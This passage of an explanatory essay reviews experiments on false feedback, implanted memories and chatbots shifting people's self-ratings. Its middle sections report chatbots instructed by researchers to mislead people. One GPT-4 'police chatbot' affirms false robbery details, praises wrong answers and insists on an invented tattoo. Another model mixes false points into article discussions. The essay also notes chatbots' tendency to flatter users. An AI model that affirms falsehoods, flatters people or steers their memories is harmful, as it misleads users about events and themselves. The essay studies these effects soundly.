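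Jay Olson and colleagues went further and used stage magic to make a sham brain scanner seem to work. In one experiment, they told people in the scanner that it could influence which number they chose. People felt less control over their choices than when they thought the scanner was only reading their minds. They had formed a false belief about where their decisions came from, which is close to a false belief about a motive.

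In a 2023 experiment, Olson worked with Johansson and Hall, who had developed the choice blindness method. They used magic tricks to convince 59 participants that a machine could infer their preferences and detect their errors. The machine then appeared to reveal each participant's deep-seated attitudes towards charity, but the researchers had randomly assigned a positive or negative result. About 80% of participants in both groups came up with explanations for the result, and their stated attitudes shifted towards it.

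The experiment shows how readily people will justify a judgment about their own character. But participants had watched the machine apparently perform feats that no chatbot user sees, so the result is better evidence of how people might treat an AI they consider infallible than of how they treat one that regularly makes mistakes.

### Invented AI predictions

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, gave an early indication of how people treat invented statements about themselves when these are attributed to AI. Their 238 participants answered questionnaires about astrology and personality and then played a simulated investment game. Each participant then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones.

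Participants rated on seven-point scales how valid, reliable, useful and personalised each prediction was. The researchers estimated that women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group in their statistical model, would rate a favourable AI prediction 5.10 for validity. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower, and those based on personality psychology scored about the same as the AI ones. People rated the predictions as slightly more personalised than valid, although nothing in them was based on how anyone had played.

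Participants rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points less valid than favourable ones, whatever the source. That would put an unfavourable AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. So the finding that people were generally convinced applies mainly to those who received favourable predictions. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis on the same 238 participants, reports that favourable predictions also seemed more personalised, reliable and useful. This preference for favourable predictions matters because chatbots tend to flatter their users.

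People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign of "rational superstition", in which people trust AI for much the same reasons that others trust horoscopes. Part of the correlation could arise because every participant rated all three sources and some people give high ratings to everything. Still, people who scored 20 points higher on a paranormal belief scale running from 15 to 95 rated the AI predictions about 0.4 points more valid.

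More analytic thinkers were no more sceptical of the AI predictions. They rated them as slightly more valid, but the difference could have been due to chance. They may have had little to analyse, since participants had just played a game that could easily have been the basis for a real prediction. Telling users to think critically may not help much if they have no facts to check the AI's claims against.

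The experiment measured only whether people rated the predictions as accurate, not whether they now saw themselves as better or worse investors. Lee describes the predictions as demonstrably false, but they concerned future investing that nobody had observed. They were baseless, and some could have come true by luck.

### Inferences from people's own chats

AI systems can now draw inferences about people from months of real conversation, and two studies from 2026 looked at how people respond. These inferences are based on evidence, unlike Forer's invented sketch, but they can still be wrong, and the people judging them often have no better evidence of their own.

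Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, had 18 regular ChatGPT users load their chat histories into a tool that used a language model to infer things about their identity, traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. Participants picked half of these because they stood out, and the tool picked the rest because it had scored them as especially sensitive.

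Participants rated 77.2% of the 215 inferences as accurate and 7.0% as neutral, and rejected about 16% as inaccurate. They also found most of the rejected inferences uncomfortable (10.2% of the total). Some of the errors were obvious, such as treating a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, or a single request as a lasting habit. Participants could catch these mistakes because they knew what they had pasted and why.

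The 77.2% is harder to interpret. Forer's students accepted 78% of the statements in a sketch that was the same for everybody. The similarity between the two figures is a coincidence, and inferences drawn from months of someone's chats are probably more specific than statements from an astrology book. But Forer's result shows that we can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether a system has learned anything particular about a person. Monteiro and colleagues could have tested this by mixing in some inferences from other participants' chats.

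An inference rated as accurate is also not necessarily an insight, since the person may have known it already. Several participants did say they had learned something. One compared the tool to a journal and said it had brought out patterns that reading the chat logs would not have revealed. Another read that she might be socially isolated and reacted with "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference but was surprised that the system could make it. Such surprise could make a claim more persuasive, because it suggests that the system has detected something hidden.

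In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) came closer to observing people change their minds about themselves. They studied 20 young adults who had chatted for about a month with Day, the chatbot from *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* Each participant filled in a 57-question survey about values, and a language model used the chats to predict their answers. On the six-point scale, 30.1% of the predictions matched the participant's answer exactly and 63.6% came within one point. If both the predictions and the answers were random, those figures would be about 17% and 44%. The model therefore did better than chance, but more than a third of its predictions missed by at least two points.

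Yun and colleagues also checked for the effect Forer had found. They showed participants AI-written answers to questions the participants liked to ask potential friends. The AI had based some answers on the participant's chats, some on random values and some on the opposite of the participant's values, and participants weren't told which were which. They rated how much each answer was "like me" on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages were 4.83, 3.70 and 2.27, respectively. Participants could clearly tell answers based on their own chats from the others. Even so, the random answers scored slightly above the middle of the scale, and some participants explained that these answers were nice or general enough to suit anyone.

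Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing where each came from. Fifteen preferred the one based on their own survey answers and five preferred the AI's. Choosing the AI's chart wasn't necessarily a mistake, since one of the five had misread some survey questions and another thought that Korean respondents like her tended to pick middle answers.

Each participant read the AI's reasons for its predictions, written in the participant's own style and in the first person, as if the participant had written them. In the survey, one man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI had predicted a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

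He may have realised that he cared less about the subject than he had claimed. But people don't discuss everything they value with a chatbot, so the subject's absence from his conversations was poor evidence against an answer he had thought about. Yun and colleagues regard this as a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. It is also a rare example of someone revising a statement about his own values because of an AI's explanation, where both his original statement and the AI's weak evidence are on record.

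Other participants kept their own view of themselves. The AI inferred that one man cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and he laughed at the inference. It gave another participant the highest score for avoiding shame because she had joked about being embarrassed to exist. She had given herself a 3 and said that she didn't really care what others thought of her. Yun and colleagues report such cases as examples and don't count how many inferences people adopted or refused. Participants also didn't retake the survey afterwards, so it isn't clear whether the man who changed his mind about national security would have given a different answer a week later.

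### Acting on a false description

Acting on a description of oneself usually takes effort or sacrifice, unlike rating it as accurate or describing oneself differently. The evidence that false feedback changes how people act is less consistent.

Valins let his participants choose photographs to keep as payment, and they tended to choose ones that had supposedly made their hearts react. He and Alice Ray later tried to reduce people's fear of snakes by showing them slides of snakes while playing false heartbeats that indicated they weren't afraid. They reported that these people afterwards approached a live snake more closely than people who had heard the same sounds without thinking they were heartbeats. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* describes an attempt to repeat this that added a group whose false heartbeats indicated that snakes did affect them, and another that received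 no treatment. The groups didn't differ significantly on any measure of fear. False heartbeats may be enough to influence which photographs people choose but not to get a frightened person to touch a snake.

In Olson's 2023 experiment, the sham machine likewise changed what people said about charity but not how much they donated. Summers and colleagues found that an apparently targeted advert for an environmental product increased people's interest in giving to an environmental cause. According to the university's account, participants were more likely to donate, but the researchers' own summary in The Conversation reports only that they were more interested in donating. Students in the restaurant study also only said how likely they were to buy the coupon, which takes less commitment than spending money.

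People are perhaps more likely to act on a label that follows from something they have just done. The Conversation mentions a classic study in which people who had given to charity were more likely to give again if someone had called them charitable, a label they had at least partly earned. Dana's case is similar in one respect, because the chatbot was explaining a refusal that really happened, and she could refuse again.

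None of these experiments followed people through a decision as consequential as turning down a job, and most gave them a single piece of feedback. A chatbot can repeat the same description many times, including while the user is deciding what to do. Lee's thesis proposes testing whether AI predictions become self-fulfilling by giving people a prediction about their investing and then having them invest. Researchers could run a similar experiment on traits by telling some people at random that they avoid success, then offering everyone a harder task for better pay.

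## False memory experiments with human and AI interviewers

In the false feedback experiments, researchers gave people an invented description of their character or feelings. Other researchers have given people false information about their past, which can lead to false memories. Dana's memory of her father going silent when she won a school prize would be a false memory if it never happened. Researchers can usually show that a memory is false because they filmed the original event, wrote the text the person read or asked the person's family. In several of these experiments, a chatbot supplied the false information.

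### Leading questions and invented childhoods

In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going when they "hit" each other. For other participants, they replaced "hit" with verbs such as "smashed" or "contacted", and the speed estimates varied markedly with the verb. A week later, they asked some participants whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but those who had heard "smashed" said yes more often than those who had heard "hit". This suggests that the wording affected people's memory of the accident, not just their guesses about speed.

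Later experimenters put the false detail into the question. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus says that slipping falsehoods into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory. If a chatbot asked Dana how old she was when she first noticed that her father resented her success, she would probably think about her age and might never consider whether he resented it.

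Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell went on to suggest a whole event. In their 1995 study, they gave participants accounts of real childhood experiences, supplied by relatives, along with an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) states that 25% of participants reported a false memory of the event, as did 35% in a larger replication by Gillian Murphy and others. The paper also cites a pooled analysis by Alan Scoboria and others, who applied one standard to the reports of 423 people from eight such studies. They classified 30.4% of the reports as false memories and found that another 23% showed some acceptance of the event. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the experimenters mentioned facts about the participant's own life, asked the participant to imagine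 the event, and didn't show a photograph of it.

These figures depend on what counts as a memory, which researchers dispute. One participant may describe crying beside a fountain, another may say he can half picture the shop, and a third may decide that the event must have happened because his mother says so. The systematic review that put the figure at 15% would have excluded many of the vaguer reports. The difference between remembering an event and believing it happened is crucial in court, where a witness has to say what she saw, but it matters less for self-knowledge. Dana can explain her life by her father's silence if she believes in it, even if she can't picture it, so the 23% who accepted the event without remembering it are relevant too.

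Relatives are also not fully reliable about what happened. Many small children get lost for a few minutes, and a parent may have forgotten or never known, so some of the mall memories could be true. Other researchers have suggested rarer events to participants, such as a ride in a hot-air balloon.

### Accepting blame

While the participants in these studies came to believe that something had happened to them, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel persuaded some people in 1996 that they had done something they hadn't. Students were warned that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer, then typed letters that an assistant read aloud. When the computer crashed, the experimenter accused them of pressing the key, though none of them had. Of the students, 69% signed a confession, but only 28% seemed to believe it, judging by what they told someone else afterwards, and 9% made up details of how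 it had happened. False confessions and beliefs were most common when the students had to type fast and the assistant claimed to have seen them press the key.

Most of the students who signed were therefore only complying, but the rest had acquired a false belief about their own behaviour. People barely notice a slip of the finger, so a student who trusted the assistant had no clear memory that contradicted the assistant's account. Similarly, people may not notice many of the influences on a decision at the time. But pressing the wrong key is trivial, and believing that you did it is not a belief about what sort of person you are.

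### Losing track of where an idea came from

Many of these errors involve source confusion, in which a person remembers an idea but is wrong about where it came from. A witness who answered a question about a gun may later remember the gun and assume she saw it. Delay makes this more likely, because people often forget how they learned a detail before they forget the detail.

*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people remember which ideas came from working with AI. Participants came up with ideas and then elaborated on them, using AI at both stages, one stage or neither. When they hadn't used AI, they correctly recalled the source of an idea 92.4% of the time. When they had used AI to find the idea but elaborated on it alone, they were right only 37.7% of the time. That is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss, so they must often have credited themselves with ideas they had found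 with AI. Confidence fell much less than accuracy, from 85.2 with no AI to 78.9 with AI at both stages.

If the chatbot suggested that Dana feared outdoing her father and she then thought of occasions that fitted, her conversation followed the same pattern. By the time she told her friends, she might have remembered the explanation as her own discovery, and then she would have had no reason to wonder whether the chatbot was only guessing. But people who produce a series of ideas for an experiment have little reason to remember where each came from, and Dana may have kept better track of who first made a startling claim about her family.

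Some people also accept suggestions more readily than others. The best-known test of this, by the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, uses misleading questions about a story, as Biondi and colleagues' test did. The "Yield" score counts the false suggestions a person accepts the first time, and the "Shift" score counts the answers the person changes after criticism from the tester. The two scores help to separate people who fill gaps in their memory with details from the question from people who give way under pressure. But the story means nothing to the listener, so a low score doesn't guarantee that someone would resist a suggestion about her own childhood.

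### Memories that emerged in therapy

Researchers can't ethically try to implant memories of serious abuse, so the evidence about such memories comes mainly from therapy. This evidence is relevant to chatbots because, like therapists, they hold long, private conversations with people who want to understand why they feel as they do.

*A court ruled case on therapy-induced false memories* (Otgaar, Curci and colleagues, 2022) describes an Italian case that is unusually well documented because the therapist's 14 sessions with a teenage girl, whom the researchers call Sara, were recorded on video. Before the sessions began in 2016, social workers had told Sara that a friend of her father's had abused her when she was small. She didn't remember this, and there was no sign that she remembered any abuse by her father.

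Early in the therapy, Sara could describe only an image of herself in a pink dress, sitting on a sofa next to the friend, and she didn't know what it referred to. The therapist repeatedly asked questions that assumed she had been abused, and Sara often answered with a single word. On average, he spoke 3,291 words and she spoke 1,219. The image gradually gained detail until it was "not a picture anymore but like a short movie". She then began to confuse the friend with her father, and in the fourteenth session she identified her father as the abuser. In that session, the therapist was using eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR), in which a patient recalls a distressing memory while following the therapist's moving finger. Some experiments have linked such eye movements to false memories, but others have not, and clinicians who use EMDR deny that it is suggestive.

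In November 2021, a court found that the therapist had implanted a false memory and sentenced him to four years in prison. Otgaar and colleagues don't name him, but the sentence matches the one Reggionline reported for Claudio Foti, a therapist in a widely publicised case in the town of Bibbiano. An appeal court acquitted Foti in June 2023 (ANSA, *Psychiatrist cleared on appeal in fostering abuse case*, 2023), and the supreme court made the acquittal final in April 2024 (ANSA, *Bibbiano Foti assolto anche in Cassazione*, 2024). Citing the case as proof that the Italian courts established that a therapist implanted a memory would therefore be wrong.

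The acquittal doesn't show that Sara's memory was true, either. The recordings are good evidence that her account changed and that the therapist's suggestions came before some of the changes. They can't show how her account would have developed with a different therapist, or what happened when she was a young child.

Other evidence comes from retractors, people who remembered abuse and later decided that it hadn't happened. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 articles about them. In one survey of 40 retractors, 37 said their memories had emerged during therapy, and 33 said the therapist had suggested abuse before they remembered any. In another survey, 20 retractors reported more social pressure while recovering the memories than while giving them up, and giving them up took longer than recovering them.

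The psychologist Joseph de Rivera studied how 56 retractors had formed their memories. He thought that 23 had mainly trusted their therapist as an authority and accepted the therapist's suggestions, and that another 10 had been looking for a cause of their problems and had built a story about one with the therapist's help. Someone who asks a chatbot why she keeps ruining her relationships is also looking for a cause, and she could build such a story without regarding the chatbot as an authority.

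Retractors can stop believing in an event and still seem to remember it. On average, they rated their belief before retracting at 6.09 and their belief afterward at 2.61, but the strength of their recollection did not clearly change. External evidence, such as media reports about similar cases, was the most important reason they gave for doubting the memory.

However, a retraction doesn't prove that the original memory was false, and retractors' accounts of what their therapists said are memories too. Recovered memories can also be real. A person may have forgotten that she once talked about an event, or she may realise only as an adult that what happened to her was abuse. In a French survey that Otgaar and colleagues discuss, about a third of the people who reported recovered memories had always remembered the event but later came to see it differently. So when a conversation changes how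 someone understands her past, the new understanding may be correct.

### A police chatbot that praised wrong answers

Chan and colleagues, including Loftus, tested whether a chatbot could create false memories. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop. After the participants played a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

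The control group had no interview. A second group answered an online survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was whether there had been a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved on after each reply. In the fourth group, a chatbot running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 asked the questions and commented on the answers. The researchers described both chatbots as an AI police chatbot.

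The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to support the false details. If a participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot said this was correct, repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car there, explained why this might help the police and praised the participant's attention to detail. If a participant rejected a false detail, the chatbot was to use phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". One participant correctly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, but that the tattoo was easy to miss and only a few people had noticed it. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

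After another short break, everyone answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted any answer above 4 to one of the five critical questions as a false memory. A week later, all but six participants returned and answered the same questions again.

| Group | False memories on the same day | False memories a week later |
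|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five critical questions, not of people. On the first day, participants in the GPT-4 group reported an average of 1.82 false details out of five, or 36.4%, compared with 0.54 in the control group. The paper sometimes wrongly describes the 36.4% as the share of users the chatbot misled.

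On the first day, the GPT-4 group had significantly more false memories than any other group. The scripted chatbot and survey groups did not differ reliably, so there is no clear evidence that misleading questions are more effective in a chat window. The GPT-4 chatbot's comments, which combined agreement, praise, contradiction, repetition and invented elaboration, seem to have caused the increase. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

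Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which human interviewers also increased false memories by confirming wrong answers, and an experiment in which a social robot misled people about as much as other people did. As Loftus told The Atlantic, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." No group in the robbery experiment had a human interviewer making the same comments, so the results don't show that a chatbot is more misleading than a person would be.

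Chan and colleagues partly blame sycophancy for people's high confidence in their false memories. But the chatbot was agreeing with a falsehood it had introduced, and it contradicted people who doubted that falsehood. An ordinary sycophantic chatbot would probably have given in to the person who doubted the tattoo. The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to mislead people, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary one would mislead them by accident. The closest everyday equivalent may be a chatbot that guesses something about a user and warmly agrees when she tentatively accepts the guess.

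#### What remained after a week

The GPT-4 group had almost the same number of false memories after a week as on the first day. The gap between it and the control group narrowed from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4 because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled. The GPT-4 group still had significantly more false memories than the control group, but no longer significantly more than the survey or scripted chatbot groups. The effect of the interview lasted, but there is much weaker evidence that the chatbot's comments had a lasting effect of their own.

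The rise in the control group is puzzling because nobody had interviewed those participants. Chan and colleagues suggest source confusion. The confusion most likely came from the first memory test, where everyone answered questions about whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, put cash into a backpack and so on. A week later, a participant might have remembered the backpack from the question and thought she had seen it in the video.

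People can also add familiar details without anyone suggesting them. Otgaar and colleagues describe a standard test in which people study words such as "bed", "tired", "dream" and "pillow" and then remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list. A participant who forgot how the robbers arrived could have remembered a car because she knew that robbers often have one. Similarly, Dana's general ideas about proud or disappointed fathers could influence what she remembers about her own.

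#### How sure people were

Any answer of 5 or higher counted as a false memory, whether the participant leaned slightly towards yes or was certain. The researchers measured confidence by subtracting 4 from the answer, so false memories scored from 1 to 3. On the first day, the average score was 1.02 in the GPT-4 group, 0.84 in the survey group and 0.48 in the control group. The GPT-4 group's average was reliably higher than the control group's, but not reliably higher than the survey group's.

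Even these figures are hard to interpret, because an average below 1 is possible only if the calculation counted some people as zero for having no false memory. A group with more false memories would then get a higher average even if its members were no surer of each one. The measure therefore doesn't support the common summary that the chatbot doubled people's confidence in their false memories. For comparison, average confidence in true memories was more than 2 in every group.

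Some people may also have been more susceptible than others. People had more false memories if they had little experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general, or a strong interest in crime. But the researchers tested more than a dozen factors, so one of these results could easily be due to chance. How trustworthy people found the AI did not predict how many false memories they had. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that people's opinion of a chatbot did not predict how far their values shifted.

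### Articles, summaries and witness statements

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025) compared a misleading conversation with a misleading text. According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), 180 people each read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group then did nothing further, one read an honest AI summary of the article, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. The researchers used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and instructed the misleading versions to mix false points with true ones. Finally, participants said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

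The people who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest true ones. They did worse than those who had read the misleading summary, so in this experiment the conversation seems to have had an effect beyond that of the false information. The summary's effect is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

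The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their memories than any other condition did. This result differs from that of the robbery experiment, perhaps because slipping false points into a discussion confuses people, while praising their answers reassures them. If so, praise might be the greater danger to self-knowledge, since confused people have a reason to check. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

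AI can also mislead people without a conversation. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that misleading AI summaries of a video reduced people's accuracy about it from 84% to 45%. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues first showed people a set of images. People who then saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited versions of those images reported 2.05 times as many false memories as people who saw the unedited images again.

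In all the experiments above, the researchers set out to mislead people. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The researchers showed 28 people a 36-second security video of an apparent robbery and, 15 minutes later, asked them to write a witness statement with help from GPT. Some used the default version, and others used one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour later, everyone answered questions about the video.

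People who used the default version chose their own approaches. Some built on what they already remembered, some treated GPT as a memory coach, and some asked it what they might have missed. This last request is risky because a chatbot that has only the witness's account must guess what is missing. Those who felt they understood the incident clearly also tended to trust GPT's output more. In the guided group, people's sense of how clearly they remembered matched their actual recall more closely.

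Users of the default version also judged the intruder more harshly. This is relevant because it concerns how people interpreted someone's conduct, not only which details they remembered. But the study was small and had no group that wrote without GPT, so we don't know whether the default version made people harsher, the guided version made them more lenient, or the groups differed by chance. There was also no correct degree of disapproval to compare their judgments with.

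A chatbot can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses to a mock event gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot, to a person, or to no one. When human interviewers questioned them all a week later, those who had given a first account to either one remembered more, and more accurately, than those who had given none. Recalling the event early seems to have strengthened the memory, as long as nobody added anything to it. So a chatbot's effect on memory depends heavily on whether it asks people what they remember or tells them what happened.

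The models in the robbery and article experiments are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with current ones. Newer models might produce more convincing falsehoods if someone instructed them to, but they might also refuse more often. A more useful experiment for Dana would test what a current chatbot does without any such instruction, when it has no record of the event and the user asks for help remembering.

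### From a robber's tattoo to one's own motives

It is partly reasonable to infer that a chatbot that can make people falsely remember a tattoo can also give them false beliefs about their own motives. A question about a person's motives can contain a false assumption, just as a question about a robbery can. A chatbot can praise a tentative answer about a marriage as readily as one about a car, and people can forget who first suggested an idea on either subject.

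But the witnesses had seen the robbery, even if they missed or forgot parts of it, and the false details competed with what they had seen. Dana never saw her motive in this way and has to infer it. If she accepts the chatbot's explanation, she has accepted a bad inference, which isn't a false memory. A false memory would require her to remember feeling afraid as she typed when she hadn't felt afraid.

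This difference could make people more vulnerable to suggestions about motives, because they may have no memory that contradicts the suggestion. It could also make them less vulnerable, because people have opinions about their own character and may resist a description that doesn't fit, whereas they have little at stake in whether a stranger had a tattoo. The studies of invented childhood events show that people can accept false suggestions even about personally important things. But in those studies the false event usually seemed to come from the participant's own family, and a chatbot can't offer a relative's word. We therefore can't use the 36.4% from the robbery experiment, or the 30.4% from the childhood studies, to estimate how often people would accept a false motive.

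False memories could affect beliefs about motives more directly, by serving as evidence for those beliefs. Suppose the chatbot suggests that Dana fears outdoing her father and asks whether he ever reacted badly to her success. She thinks of the school prize, tries to imagine that evening and pictures him saying nothing at dinner. The chatbot calls this very revealing. A week later she remembers the scene vividly and has forgotten that she imagined it. The memory now seems like independent evidence for the chatbot's theory, but she would never have pictured the silence if the chatbot hadn't suggested the theory.

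The memory could be only partly false. Perhaps Dana's father really was quiet that evening because he had worked a double shift, and she now remembers the prize as the reason. This would be harder to correct than a wholly invented scene, because her brother would confirm that their father hardly spoke. Even if her father had resented the prize, that wouldn't prove that she refused a job decades later because of him.

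Each step in this sequence has some experimental support, but no experiment seems to have followed people through all of them with a chatbot. Correcting the memory also may not correct the person's belief about their motive. Suppose Dana's brother shows her a video of their father giving a proud speech at the dinner. Like some retractors, she might stop believing in the silence but still picture it. She might also keep the explanation, as Valins's participants kept their preferences after learning that the heartbeats were fake.

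## Experiments in which AI conversation changed people's self-ratings

In the memory experiments, researchers could prove that a belief was false, but the belief was usually about a robbery or an article. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are closer to Dana's situation because people talked with or worked alongside an AI and then rated their own traits, abilities or conduct. These experiments show fairly clearly that such ratings can change, but it is much harder to tell why they changed or whether they became less accurate.

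### Self-ratings that moved towards the chatbot's

People's views of themselves tend to converge when they talk to each other, even in a single conversation. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tested whether the same thing happens with a chatbot. In the study, 92 American adults rated how well 20 traits applied to them, using sliders from 0 to 100%. Twelve traits were positive, such as cheerful and loyal, and eight were negative, such as cranky and jealous. The participants then chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again. Half of them, chosen at random, discussed personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, and the other half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

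To get ratings for the chatbot, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same scale 100 times and averaged its answers. A language model's answers to a personality questionnaire don't necessarily describe anything like a human character, but these matched how participants saw the chatbot, correlating at 0.95 with their average ratings of it across the 20 traits.

The researchers then measured how far each person was from the chatbot. For every trait, they took the size of the gap between the two ratings, whichever was higher, and added up the 20 gaps:

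$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} |s_i - a_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is the person's rating for trait $i$ and $a_i$ is the chatbot's, both from 0 to 1. If Dana rated herself 0.50 for cheerful and the chatbot's average was 0.79, that trait would add 0.29 to the total. The distance would be 0 if the ratings matched on every trait.

Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or from about 21 to 19 percentage points per trait across 20 traits. Among people who discussed impersonal topics, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. The distance fell significantly more in the personal group than in the impersonal group, so the topic seems to have affected how much it changed.

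The shift was small compared with how much people's answers varied anyway. Across all 92 participants, the first and second ratings differed by about 8 points per trait, but the net shift toward the chatbot was only about 1 point.

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any change in how they saw themselves. In the personal group, 33 of 46 people (72%) said they hadn't. This is limited evidence that the chatbot influenced people without their noticing, because someone whose ratings moved by two points on a 100-point slider is nearly right to report no change, and some of the 33 probably hadn't moved towards the chatbot at all.

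Unlike Forer, the chatbot did not give participants character sketches. A keyword search found the 20 traits in only 13 of 1,919 conversation turns. But the search would have missed a reply like "what a lovely thing to do for your sister", so some participants may have received a lot of praise.

### A better mood or a borrowed personality

GPT-4o's ratings were higher than the participants' for cheerfulness, enthusiasm and confidence, and lower for all eight negative traits. Participants who left the chat feeling better about themselves would therefore have moved their self-ratings closer to the chatbot's, even if its personality had no effect on them. Discussing personal topics such as their proudest accomplishment and most treasured memory could easily have made them feel better. No group discussed these topics with a person, wrote about them alone, or simply waited ten minutes and filled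 in the scale again.

Some of the shift may come from repeating the scale or from chatting about any topic, since the impersonal group moved in the same direction, almost half as far. Li and colleagues argue that this group rules out an effect of rating oneself twice, because its shift wasn't significant.

The averages for individual traits allow a partial test. Participants initially gave themselves higher ratings than the chatbot's for being generous, organized, affectionate and loyal. These four ratings should have fallen if participants were becoming more like the chatbot, and risen if they just felt better about themselves. The table compares these traits with two for which both explanations predict the same change. The averages cover all 92 participants, including those who discussed cats.

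| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 |

Two of the four ratings rose slightly and two fell slightly, so they don't favor either explanation. The other traits slightly favor the chatbot's personality as the explanation. On the 14 traits where GPT-4o's ratings were clearly more flattering than the participants', the participants' ratings improved by an average of about 3 points. They hardly changed for "trustworthy" and "sincere", where the chatbot's and participants' ratings were almost equal at the start, although a general rise in self-regard should have raised those too.

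But people had already rated themselves at around 85 for both, so those ratings had less room to rise. A good mood might also make someone feel less cranky without making her feel more sincere. The three largest changes were in hot-tempered, cranky and stingy, and the first two come close to describing moods.

People whose self-ratings moved further towards the chatbot's personality also enjoyed the conversation more. The researchers think that becoming more like the chatbot made people enjoy the chat more, but it could equally be that enjoying the chat improved their view of themselves. A better experiment would give the chatbot an unflattering personality. If people enjoyed talking to a disorganized chatbot and then rated themselves as less organized, mood couldn't explain the change.

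The self-ratings of participants who discussed personal topics also became slightly more alike. The average distance between any two people fell from 5.32 to 5.07. The researchers worry about what might happen when millions of people talk to the same model. Their test treated 1,035 pairs as separate observations, although all the pairs came from the same 46 people, so the result is less statistically certain than reported. A general improvement in mood could also have made the ratings more alike.

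Even if GPT-4o's personality did cause the shift, we don't know whether people's self-descriptions became less accurate. Li and colleagues imagine someone indifferent to other people who comes to see himself as enthusiastic and then gets into conflicts. But if a woman had always rated herself as crankier than her friends would rate her, the shift would have made her self-description more accurate. Ratings from friends could have helped settle this. We also don't know whether the shift lasted, because people rated themselves straight after the chat. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift in values had disappeared by the next round.

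### Confidence that follows a machine's

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did have a record to check people's beliefs against. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. Participants said how sure they were of each prediction, from 51% to 100%. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 alone again.

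The AI was a statistical classifier, not a chatbot. It displayed a prediction and a confidence percentage, which averaged 80%, and its predictions were right 80% of the time. Participants always gave their own answer and confidence first, so they couldn't copy the number on the screen.

In the second round, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's. In the third, without the AI, the effect weakened, but their confidence was still closer to the AI's than at the start. Their own accuracy averaged about 64% and did not change noticeably. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

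In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level meant overestimating themselves more. Suppose a man gets 64% of his predictions right and is 70% sure on average. If working alongside the AI raises his confidence to 76% without changing his accuracy, he overestimates himself by 12 points instead of 6. The same influence would help someone who had been more confident than the AI, because it would lower his confidence.

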